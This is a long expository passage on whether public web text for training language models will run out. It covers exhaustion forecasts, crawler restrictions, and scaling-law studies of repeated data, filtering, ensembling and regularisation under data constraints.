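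Villalobos and colleagues weighted the two forecasts equally by averaging the probabilities each gave for the size of the largest dataset in each year. They then compared the combined forecast with their estimate of the stock and found a median exhaustion date of 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. At 2.4 times a year, that becomes 36 trillion after one year, 86 trillion after two, 207 trillion after three and 498 trillion after four. The number of years needed to reach 400 trillion is

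ln(400/15) ÷ ln(2.4) ≈ 3.7

which ends at about the start of 2028. Because growth is so fast, large errors in the stock move the date only a little. Doubling the stock delays exhaustion by about nine and a half months.

Not counting repetition, the stock is only about 100 trillion tokens. A developer on the trend would have used each token once by mid-2026, about a year and a half earlier. From then until the later date, the projected growth would have to come from training on the same tokens again.

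The stock would run out sooner if developers overtrain their models, which means using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. At five times the compute-optimal ratio, the projected date moves to 2027, and a training run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use the whole stock, compared with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP without overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues also considered a ratio 100 times the optimal one, which would have exhausted the stock in 2025. They found that overtraining by this much could maximise a developer's profits under some assumptions about demand.

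Their factor of five has turned out to be sensible, at least for Microsoft. Microsoft AI estimates that the compute-optimal range for its own design is roughly 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. It trained its final model on about 860 per active parameter, or four to nine times as many.

### How the forecast has done so far

The first version, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would be fully used by 2024, according to the summary that Villalobos and colleagues published with their revision. The 2022 abstract was more cautious: "likely before 2026". Both dates were based on a stock of only about 10 trillion high-quality tokens.

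Training sets did pass that size in 2024, when Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 used 18 trillion. The group had therefore judged the growth of datasets fairly well but underestimated the supply of text. Counting more web text and allowing for repetition made the estimated stock 30 to 40 times as large. Datasets that grow 2.4 times a year take about four years to grow by that factor, which matches almost exactly the revision of the date from 2024 to 2028.

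Since the revision, the supply estimate has held up better than the growth rate. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 were exactly 2.4 times Llama 3's total a year before, which matched the trend. The largest disclosed total for text alone is still 36 trillion. At the trend rate, it would have reached 86 trillion in April 2026 and would reach about 150 trillion in December 2026. Even starting from 10 trillion in 2024, it would have reached 58 trillion by 2026. Its growth since April 2024 averages only about 1.4 times a year.

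Companies differ in how much their training data has grown between model generations. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, according to Kili Technology, which sells data services. Based on V4's release date of April 23, 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), that is growth of about 1.8 times a year. Microsoft used 30 trillion tokens for MAI-Thinking-1 and the same number for a smaller, previous-generation model.

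Slower growth postpones the projected date. If the largest text dataset, at 36 trillion tokens, resumed growing 2.4 times a year in December 2026, it would reach 400 trillion in the autumn of 2029. At 1.4 times a year, it would take until about 2034. Epoch AI's database shows language model datasets growing 3.7 times a year since 2010. At that rate, Llama 3's dataset of 15 trillion tokens would have grown to 400 trillion by October 2026. No developer has disclosed a dataset near that size, so the long-run rate doesn't describe the last two years well.

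All of this applies only to developers who publish their totals, and most of them have far less compute than the leading laboratories. MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, roughly an eightieth of Grok 4's total. If the compute that closed laboratories use for pretraining were growing fivefold a year, their compute-optimal datasets would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year, close to the old trend. But some of the new compute has gone to later stages of training. In 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on those stages, where extra compute brought better returns.

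So dataset growth could pause for reasons other than a shortage. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reports that people mostly blamed disappointing results from larger pretraining runs on a lack of good data, but that the public evidence also fits other explanations. Microsoft left web text unused, which suggests that general text was not in short supply, but it repeated mathematics data in training, which shows that some kinds were already scarce.

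Larger training runs would make the supply of public text a constraint again. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models at the time of publication. A model trained with 1,000 times Grok 4's compute would use 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and its compute-optimal dataset would be about 1,300 trillion tokens, more than three times the effective stock of public text. Epoch AI expects developers to fill the gap with synthetic data and with images, video and other material.

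### Websites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can also reduce the supply by limiting what developers are allowed to collect. They usually do this with robots.txt, a small file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. The file is a request, and a crawler's operator can ignore it.

Shayne Longpre led a 2024 audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from. The audit found that restrictions had risen sharply on the most heavily used sources, including news sites and other well-maintained publications. Across all of C4, a widely used collection of web text from 2019, owners had fully restricted only about 5% of the tokens.

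Losses of this size would hardly change the forecast. If the amount of data used for training grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, removing 5% of the stock would make it run out about three weeks sooner, and removing a third would make it run out five or six months sooner. The effect on quality could be greater, because the owners who restrict crawlers tend to have the most valuable text.

Blocking AI crawlers has since become easier, and evading the blocks has become harder. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, so those owners must now opt in to crawling rather than opt out. Cloudflare refuses the connection itself, so a crawler's operator can't simply ignore the block as it could a request not to crawl. At the same time, the company began testing "pay per crawl", in which an owner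 sets a price for each page and Cloudflare turns away crawlers whose operators won't pay. AI developers could pay to return some of the text closed off by default blocking to their training sets.

Developers who respect these restrictions can still collect a lot of data. Microsoft AI says that its crawler obeys robots.txt and similar instructions in web pages, and the company assembled 29.2 trillion unique tokens, including web pages from as late as September 2025. It also used Common Crawl and datasets bought from other companies, so the total can't be used to work out how much its own crawler had to skip.

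A new block does not delete the copies already in Common Crawl's archive, though an owner's objection may still affect whether a developer has the right to use them. Pages not yet written have no earlier copy, so the restrictions will matter most for recent events, new research and new software.

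## What happens when computing power grows and text does not?

A developer that has used all the text it can get can still improve its models by using more compute, either to train larger models or to train on the same text again. But each further increase in compute lowers the loss by less than it would if the amount of text were growing too, and too many passes over the same text make a model worse.

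### The lowest loss that a fixed amount of text allows

By the loss formula, a model trained on D tokens cannot reach a loss below E + B/D^b, however large it is. This minimum depends on the fitted constants, and those Hoffmann and colleagues published were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points on a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values, and that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. Their refit gives E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. These values agree with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, while the original constants implied about 70.

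| Training tokens | Data term B/D^b, refit | Floor E + B/D^b, refit | Data term, original constants without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.032 | 1.849 | 0.072 |
| 100 trillion | 0.016 | 1.833 | 0.042 |
| 400 trillion | 0.0095 | 1.827 | 0.028 |

Increasing the training data from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 400 trillion, roughly the whole effective stock, lowers the loss floor by only 0.022. A reduction this small can still matter, because most of the loss is the irreducible E and all progress comes from the small remainder. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is just 0.026 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla did better on nearly every task.

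These figures are extrapolations. The experiments behind the formula used at most 500 billion tokens, and the last row assumes 800 times as many. The standard error of E is 0.03, about as large as the data term at 15 trillion tokens, so the exact height of the floor is uncertain. The drop from one row to the next doesn't depend on E, but it is about twice as large with the original constants as with the refitted ones.

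Many current models are also well above their floor because their developers overtrained them. For Llama 3 70B, the refit gives a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.032. Using ten times as many parameters with the same text would have lowered the predicted loss by 0.045, more than the 0.032 possible with unlimited text at the original size. Developers of such models can respond to a shortage of text by building larger ones, although these cost more to run.

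### What a repeated token is worth

The other option is to train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how well this works by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. In one comparison, they trained two models of 8.7 billion parameters, one with a single pass through 178 billion tokens of web text and the other with four passes through a quarter of that text. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

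To turn such results into a law, they assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what a token has left to teach each time it trains on it. Each repeat is then worth slightly less than the one before, and adding up all the repeats gives approximately

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. D' is the amount of fresh text that would train the model equally well, and it replaces D in the loss formula. The constant R* sets how fast repeats lose their value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate R* at about 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. After 15 repeats, another pass is worth 37% as much as fresh text. D' can't exceed U × (1 + R*), or about 16 times the unique text, however long training goes on.

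With 100 trillion unique tokens, a middle estimate of the good text on the indexed web, the law gives these values in trillions of tokens:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens, R* = 15.4 | Worth in fresh tokens, R* = 7.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 370 | 350 |
| 8 | 800 | 660 | 560 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,060 | 760 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,520 | 870 |
| No limit | – | 1,640 | 880 |

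The lower value of R* in the last column comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), in which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues fitted the same law to their own runs. They got 14 when they trained with much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, and 24 when they refitted the law to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs. R* evidently depends on how the models are built and trained.

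The uncertainty in R* hardly matters for a few passes. Across all these values, four passes over 100 trillion tokens are worth between 350 and 380 trillion fresh tokens, which supports the practice of counting good text three or four times in the effective stock. Forty passes could be worth anywhere from 870 to about 2,000 trillion, but the added benefit is small by then. With R* at 15.4 and Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, going from one pass to four lowers the data term from 0.016 to 0.010, and the next 36 passes lower it only to 0.006.

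### When another pass does harm

Under this law, an extra pass over the same text can stop helping but never makes the model worse. Real models overfit, meaning they memorise their training text and get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in, for example, models trained for 44 passes, but removed such runs as outliers before fitting their law. They expected suitable training settings could prevent the problem.

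Kim and colleagues studied this problem by limiting themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but allowing unlimited compute. With standard settings, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell over the first passes through the text and then began to rise. Larger models didn't solve the problem, as a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one even with the best number of passes for each size.

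Lovelace and colleagues built overfitting into the formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their simplest law counts every repeated token as if it were fresh, then adds a penalty:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant, about 0.023 with standard settings. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model can more easily memorise a small dataset. This law accounted for 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated-data runs, compared with 58% for the same law without the penalty. Under a more flexible form of the law, a 250-million-parameter model that makes eight passes over 200 million tokens has a penalty of 0.135, which is large compared with the terms above.

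For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best model under Muennighoff and colleagues' law has 950 million parameters and trains for seven passes over the data. Under the penalty law, it has 2.2 billion parameters and trains for three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one reached a loss of about 2.88, lower than the smaller one's 2.96.

Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had used for single-pass training, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on differently processed text. These constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs. With refitted constants, the older law also favoured larger models and fewer passes. Past a certain compute budget, then, a developer with a fixed dataset should make fewer passes and use the compute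 to train a larger model. The threshold for the largest models is unknown, because no run in the study came close to their scale.

### Larger models lose more when text is scarce

The formula used so far has another weakness: it adds separate terms for model size and data. If a developer has 100 million tokens instead of 400 million, the predicted loss rises by the same amount for a tiny model as for a huge one. That is hard to believe, because a tiny model can't absorb everything in 100 million tokens. Another 300 million should do little for it, while a large model could use them.

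Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four datasets of 100 to 400 million tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best number of passes, learning rate and weight decay. The cost of having less text rose steadily with model size. They proposed a law, called SoftQ, in which the two limits interact:

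L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The idea behind it is that a model learns a great many separate skills, some needed often and most of them rarely. How many it learns depends on whichever is scarcer, room in the model or examples in the text. The constant ρ sets how sharply one limit gives way to the other, and α sets how fast the loss falls as the model learns more skills. Xu and colleagues compared the typical error of several laws, measured as the root mean square difference between predicted and actual loss:

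| Law | All 20 combinations | 400-million-token runs, predicted from smaller datasets | Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| SoftQ | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

SoftQ has five fitted constants, the same number as the Chinchilla formula, so its better fit doesn't come from extra flexibility. *Skaling* (2026) supports the same idea with a different law that links model size and data. On one large set of runs, that law had less than half the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting results for more data, but the two were about equally accurate in the most distant extrapolation from those runs.

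That is a reason not to apply SoftQ to the web as a whole. Its fitted curve for an infinitely large model approaches an irreducible loss of 0.306, far below the 1.8 from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. The loss above that 0.306 limit shrinks so slowly that halving it would take 256 times as much text. A fit to datasets that differ only fourfold in size can't establish that limit or that rate. The finding that a lack of text hurts larger models' performance more is much more secure, and it means the developers of the largest models have the most to gain from new text.

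### Mixture-of-experts models overfit sooner

Most of these experiments used dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token. Many leading models now use the mixture-of-experts design, which applies only some of them to each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs at 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. The experiments held total training tokens at 20 per active parameter and shrank the pool of unique text, so that a model made anywhere from one pass over it to more than a thousand.

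At the smallest scale, dense models could be trained for about eight passes over the same data with little damage, while mixture-of-experts models began to degrade at four. The mixture-of-experts models still performed better overall up to 16 passes because they had started with a lower loss, but at 32 they performed worse than the dense models. The severity of overfitting depended on a model's total parameters, including those inactive for any given token. Repetition affected a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as it affected mixture-of-experts models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, even though those had only 80 million active.

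Jha and colleagues suspected the router, the component that decides which experts handle each token, but the overfitting probably comes more from what the experts learn from their share of the text than from the routing. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens already went to the same main expert as at the previous check, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore trains repeatedly on much the same small share of the text. But when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training, overfitting fell sharply while the routing stayed just as rigid. In a model with 128 experts, removing a single expert did 2.3 times as much damage after 32 passes as after one pass, compared with only 1.1 times as much in a model with 16.

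*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that sparse models, which also use only part of their parameters, benefit more from repeated data than dense ones. The most likely explanation is that the studies made different comparisons. Jha and colleagues added inactive parameters to a dense model, which gave it more room to memorise. *When Data Is Scarce* describes its models by the size of their dense equivalents, which suggests that it removed parameters. If so, both results fit the view that total size drives overfitting.

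This weakens developers' case for counting text several times. It affects models such as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, though Microsoft repeated only part of its data, which is safer than repeating all of it.

### Some subjects bear more repetition than others

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, studied this more realistic case at Tsinghua University and the technology company ByteDance. They took text from one specialised field, repeated it one to seven times, and filled the rest of the training set with web text that the model saw only once. The unique specialised text amounted to between 2.5% and 10% of all training tokens. They then looked for the number of passes that gave the lowest loss on unseen text from the same field:

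| Field | Best number of passes |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Code | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 |
| Medical text | 3 to 4 |

The best number of passes was higher in fields where the model's loss was lower, with a correlation of −0.94. Predictable text can be repeated more times, perhaps because it contains fewer accidental details for a model to memorise. The amount of unique text made almost no difference to the best number. Microsoft's average of 5.28 passes over its mathematics is close to the optimum found here, and its 2.22 passes over code are well below it.

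To test whether repeats are as good as new text, the researchers also held a field's share of the training tokens constant and replaced unique text with repeats. For mathematics, four passes over a quarter of the text did nearly as well as one pass over all of it. For Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply beyond two passes. A shortage of encyclopedic text would therefore be harder to make up for with repeats than a shortage of mathematics. The damage stayed within the repeated field, since repeating mathematics barely changed the loss on news or scientific papers.

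Jha and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern in every field they tried. But they doubled the number of passes at each step, so they could easily have missed the difference between an optimum of three passes and one of six.

When Li, Gu and colleagues increased training tokens in proportion to parameters, larger models could make slightly more passes over the data. When they enlarged the model but kept the amount of data fixed, the best number of passes fell towards one. If models keep growing but the supply of text does not, repeating data could become less useful just as developers need it most, unless they change how they train.

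### How quickly the return on compute falls

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training sets will match the effective stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers could still train larger and better models after that, but each increase in compute would bring less improvement than people had come to expect.

The refitted formula gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose a developer has trained a model of 20 trillion parameters on 400 trillion tokens and then increases compute tenfold three times. If the supply of text also grows, the developer can split each increase equally between parameters and tokens, but if the supply is fixed, the whole increase goes into parameters.

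| Increase in compute | Fall in loss if text grows | Fall in loss if text is fixed | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 0.0070 | 0.0063 | 89% |
| Second tenfold | 0.0047 | 0.0028 | 60% |
| Third tenfold | 0.0031 | 0.0013 | 41% |

Epoch AI estimates that computing power grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A developer might barely notice the shortage of text for the first year and a half, but after a little over four years, each tenfold increase would bring less than half the gain it would have brought with enough text.

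The real decline could be steeper, because this calculation uses the additive formula, in which enlarging a model helps by the same amount however much text there is. Xu and colleagues found that larger models lose more from a lack of text, which means that adding parameters helps less when text is scarce. The gains in the fixed-text column are therefore probably too high.

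## How far can better training stretch the same text?

In experiments with a few hundred million tokens, better training methods have improved models as much as training on five times more text would have. These methods use far more compute on the text a developer already has. Published tests of the strongest ones stop at a few billion tokens, so any estimate of their value for the largest models is an extrapolation.

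### Stronger weight decay

In Kim and colleagues' experiments with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute, overfitting kept the loss from falling below 3.75 with standard settings.

Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks each parameter slightly at every training step. A parameter then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of weight decay, number of passes and learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. The highest of these is about 30 times the usual value.

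With these settings, larger models were always better. For a model with N billion parameters, the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

An infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, and doubling a model's size roughly halves its distance from that limit. The researchers estimated that the standard recipe would need 2.1 times as much text to match their 1.4-billion-parameter model and 2.3 times as much to reach the limit.

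### Several models instead of one

The second remedy was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order, so the models make somewhat different mistakes. Three models with 300 million parameters each, 900 million in total, already beat 3.43, the best a single model could reach at any size.

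Kim and colleagues explain this with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. Text often contains several clues to what comes next, and a single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models may learn different ones. The best settings for an ensemble also differ from those for a single model. The ensemble performed better when each model made twice as many passes over the text with half the weight decay, although each model then overfitted more.

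| Recipe | Loss with 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard settings, best model | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger model with strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Ever more models, each ever larger | 3.17 |

Every row except the first is an estimated limit that no real model reaches. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row, and this is the best-known figure from the work. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

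Training that ensemble took roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with about 16 passes over the data for each member. A compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens would take 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The ensemble therefore used about 11,000 times as much compute to get the benefit of almost four times as much text.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, raising and lowering the learning rate every two passes and saving a copy of the model each time the rate reached its low point. They trained each new copy partly to match the predictions of the one before, then weighted the copies by how well they predicted unseen text together. After about 56 passes, the ensemble matched eight separately trained models that had been trained for 256 passes in total.

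With 960 passes, it did as well as a public baseline called nanochat would have done with 12.9 times as much text. An ordinary ensemble already did as well as the baseline would have done with 10 times as much, so most of the gain came from ensembling. The 12.9 isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17 because the baselines differ.

### Putting an ensemble's gains into one small model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Developers can avoid most of this compute through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new model of the same size as each member on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for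 the best model of the student's size trained in the ordinary way. The student therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

A single 300-million-parameter model could teach a new model of the same size to outperform it, even though the teacher was trained only on the same text. The student reached a loss of about 3.43. One explanation is that the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start, much like an ensemble of two models. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) supports this explanation by finding that ensembling such self-taught models gave no lower limit on loss than ensembling ordinary ones. Training on a model's rewrites of the original text, however, did add to the benefit of ensembling.

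Kim and colleagues also tested their methods by training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, further on mathematics. Eight copies, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained on the full set of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but some of it came from better training settings. Adjusting the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The 73-billion-token run did not use these smaller batches.

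### Hiding part of the text

Xu and colleagues tested another way to discourage memorising, called masked-input regularisation. The model predicts each next token twice, once from the ordinary text and once from a copy in which a marker replaces a random share of the earlier tokens. The training software then minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

loss on the ordinary text + λ × loss on the masked text

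where λ sets how much the masked copy counts. A model can't rely on recognising a passage by some odd detail if that detail keeps disappearing, so it has to learn patterns that also work elsewhere.

In models that already had strong weight decay, the method lowered the loss at every model size when training on 100 million tokens, by 0.006 for 72 million parameters and by 0.03, from 3.347 to 3.317, for 1.4 billion. It also helped on program code without any retuning. The estimated gain, based on the paper's SoftQ law, is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The method requires extra compute during training but adds none when people use the model.

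The results on other tests are less clear. The 1.4-billion-parameter model improved on six of eight measures. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where its score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would give 50%.

### Do diffusion models need less text?

The idea of masking came from diffusion language models. These models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, and they write by filling in more tokens at each step, whereas ordinary language models write from left to right. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that diffusion models consistently overtake ordinary ones when unique text is scarce and training continues for enough passes. Adding noise to the ordinary models' training helped them but didn't close the gap.

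Xu and colleagues noticed that such comparisons had used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which is too low for an ordinary model that makes many passes. They repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model's loss | Diffusion model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's advantage disappeared. Researchers can calculate only an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss, so its true loss may be a little lower than the table shows, and the second row is best read as a tie. Results at 140 million and 664 million parameters were similar. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reached nearly the same conclusion in a different way. It attributes the benefit mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with suitable regularisation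 (methods that discourage memorising).

A developer short of text therefore has little reason to switch to diffusion models just to get more out of its data. The models' practical abilities may compare differently, because Xu and colleagues measured only losses in this comparison, and Ni and colleagues found that a model's test scores can hold up even while its loss is rising.

### Repeat the best text or keep more of it?

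Developers must also decide how strictly to filter. Stricter filtering leaves better text but less of it, so they have to repeat it more during training. Three studies from spring 2026 seem to conflict on how strict to be.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared unfiltered text from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The main experiments started with 670 million tokens, of which the loosest filter kept half and the strictest kept 2.1%. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, had a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version.

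The researchers also added documents with their words in random order. These hurt small models, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a large enough model can learn from that without getting worse at normal word order. Text that is well written but false should do more damage. However, in a small check of four subjects, Common Crawl documents that supported the right answer to an exam question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

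In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed repeated high-quality text with ordinary web text. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was lower when the high-quality set was the top 10% of documents (2.33) than when it was the top 1% (2.80). The top 5% was the best choice until about 5 billion tokens, and the top 10% was best after that.

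Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik found the opposite for German in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026). They selected 28 billion tokens of coherent, informative and educational text, about 5% of the documents in their collection. A 350-million-parameter model that made 3.6 passes over this text averaged 39.2% on six tests, while one that made a single pass over 100 billion tokens of randomly chosen text averaged 34.4%. The gap was slightly larger at 1 billion parameters. At 350 million, the model trained on selected text was still ahead after 7.2 passes, when the other had trained on 200 billion different tokens.

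| Study | Parameters | Text left by the strictest filter | Longest training | Measure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and colleagues | 15 million to 7 billion | 14 million tokens | about 100 billion tokens | Loss on three English datasets | No filter, given enough compute |
| Sedova and colleagues | 101 to 805 million | 26 million tokens | about 30 billion tokens | Loss on high-quality text | A looser filter |
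| Aynetdinov and colleagues | 350 million and 1 billion | 28 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens | Six German tests | A strict filter with repeats |

The amount of filtered text relative to model size probably explains most of the disagreement. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters and compared repeated text with the same amount of fresh text. The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on

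z = extra passes ÷ unique tokens per parameter

and was about 0.02 × z^1.07, in bits per byte, a version of the loss that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. The German models had 28 to 80 strictly filtered tokens per parameter. For the larger one, 3.6 passes give a z of about 0.09 and an extra loss of less than 0.002, which better text can easily outweigh. Sedova and colleagues' strictest filter left at most 0.26 tokens per parameter. Mohri and colleagues' left 0.014 for a model of 1 billion parameters, or 0.1 in a version of the test with more filtered text. With so little text, even a few passes are costly.

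Compute also matters. Mohri and colleagues asked which text is best when compute is unlimited, while Aynetdinov and colleagues asked which is best for a fixed number of training tokens. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about ten passes over an unfiltered pool of 10 billion tokens before it beat a model trained on the filtered version. The German collection holds roughly 390 billion tokens, and even the longest run on random text covered only about half of it, so the German runs stopped long before unfiltered text could have caught up.

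The choice of measure may also contribute. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work by Saada and colleagues in which filtering improved test scores but not the loss on high-quality text. The German tests mostly cover school subjects and general knowledge, which an educational filter favours. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that perfect training would always do best on the unfiltered text, and that filtering helps only because real training methods learn more easily from clean text. This fits a pattern in which filtering matters less as models and training runs grow.

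Today's developers are mostly closer to the German case. The largest well-documented collection of filtered English web text holds 4.4 trillion unique tokens, or 44 for each parameter of a 100-billion-parameter model. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have only 0.44 tokens per parameter, and a looser filter would probably be better. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool would beat using a moderately strict filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and developers would reach it in about 2030 if training compute grew fivefold a year.

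Developers can also avoid the choice by using text of more than one quality level. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes repeating the best documents most often and weaker ones less. In a simulation of a 4.5-trillion-token run with limited data, this did better than keeping everything above a quality cut-off and repeating it equally. *Introspective X Training* (2026) keeps the weaker text but starts each document with a label rating its quality. Models trained only on the best text got worse beyond about 10²¹ FLOP, apparently because they had used it up. Training on the full range of text with labels worked better.

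### How to repeat a small collection

Mixing scarce text with fresh text lets a model repeat it more often. Sedova and colleagues found that German text mixed with English could be repeated 15 to 20 times. Li and colleagues had found that only three to six repetitions worked best for specialised text, also in a mixture. The difference is likely due to how much of the training set was repeated text. In Sedova and colleagues' best runs with their smallest German collection, the share was between 2% and 10%. In Li and colleagues' runs, a field whose unique text equalled 10% of the training tokens would have filled half the training set after five passes.

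The order of repeated text also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one portion several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats across training. They also found that repetition does more harm when text is predictable, while Li and colleagues found that text from predictable fields could be repeated more. Chai and Xiong trained on each kind of text without mixing in fresh text from elsewhere, so the two results may apply to different situations.

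### Would the gains hold at tens of trillions of tokens?

Kim and colleagues repeated their main experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. At each size, the standard recipe would have needed about five times as much text to match the combined one. They fitted a curve to each recipe's results and found that loss fell at nearly the same rate for both as the amount of text increased, which would mean the fivefold gain continues at larger sizes.

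The fitted curves aren't enough to predict whether the combined recipe's advantage would persist, disappear or grow at 15 trillion tokens, almost 10,000 times as many as in the largest experiment. If both recipes approach a loss of 1.9, the fitted rates imply that the combined recipe's loss would be about 0.04 lower at that size. But the fitted limits for the different recipes range from 1.89 to 1.96, a difference larger than the predicted gain.

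The models in these experiments also differ greatly from those that developers sell. Kim and colleagues' largest had seven parameters for every token of text, while Llama 3 70B had 214 tokens for every parameter. If Chai and Xiong's formula holds at that scale, four passes over Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have raised its loss by only about 0.0002 bits per byte compared with fresh text. Strong weight decay would then have almost no overfitting to prevent. Lovelace and colleagues found that it reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70% but made models worse when they were trained on each token only once.

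To get the full benefit, developers would have to build much larger models for the same amount of text. If Kim and colleagues' best ensemble were scaled up proportionally to train on 15 trillion tokens, it would have five models of about 105 trillion parameters each. Training it would take around 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 1,500 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Distillation would produce a final model that needs little compute to run, but the developer would still have to train the ensemble first.

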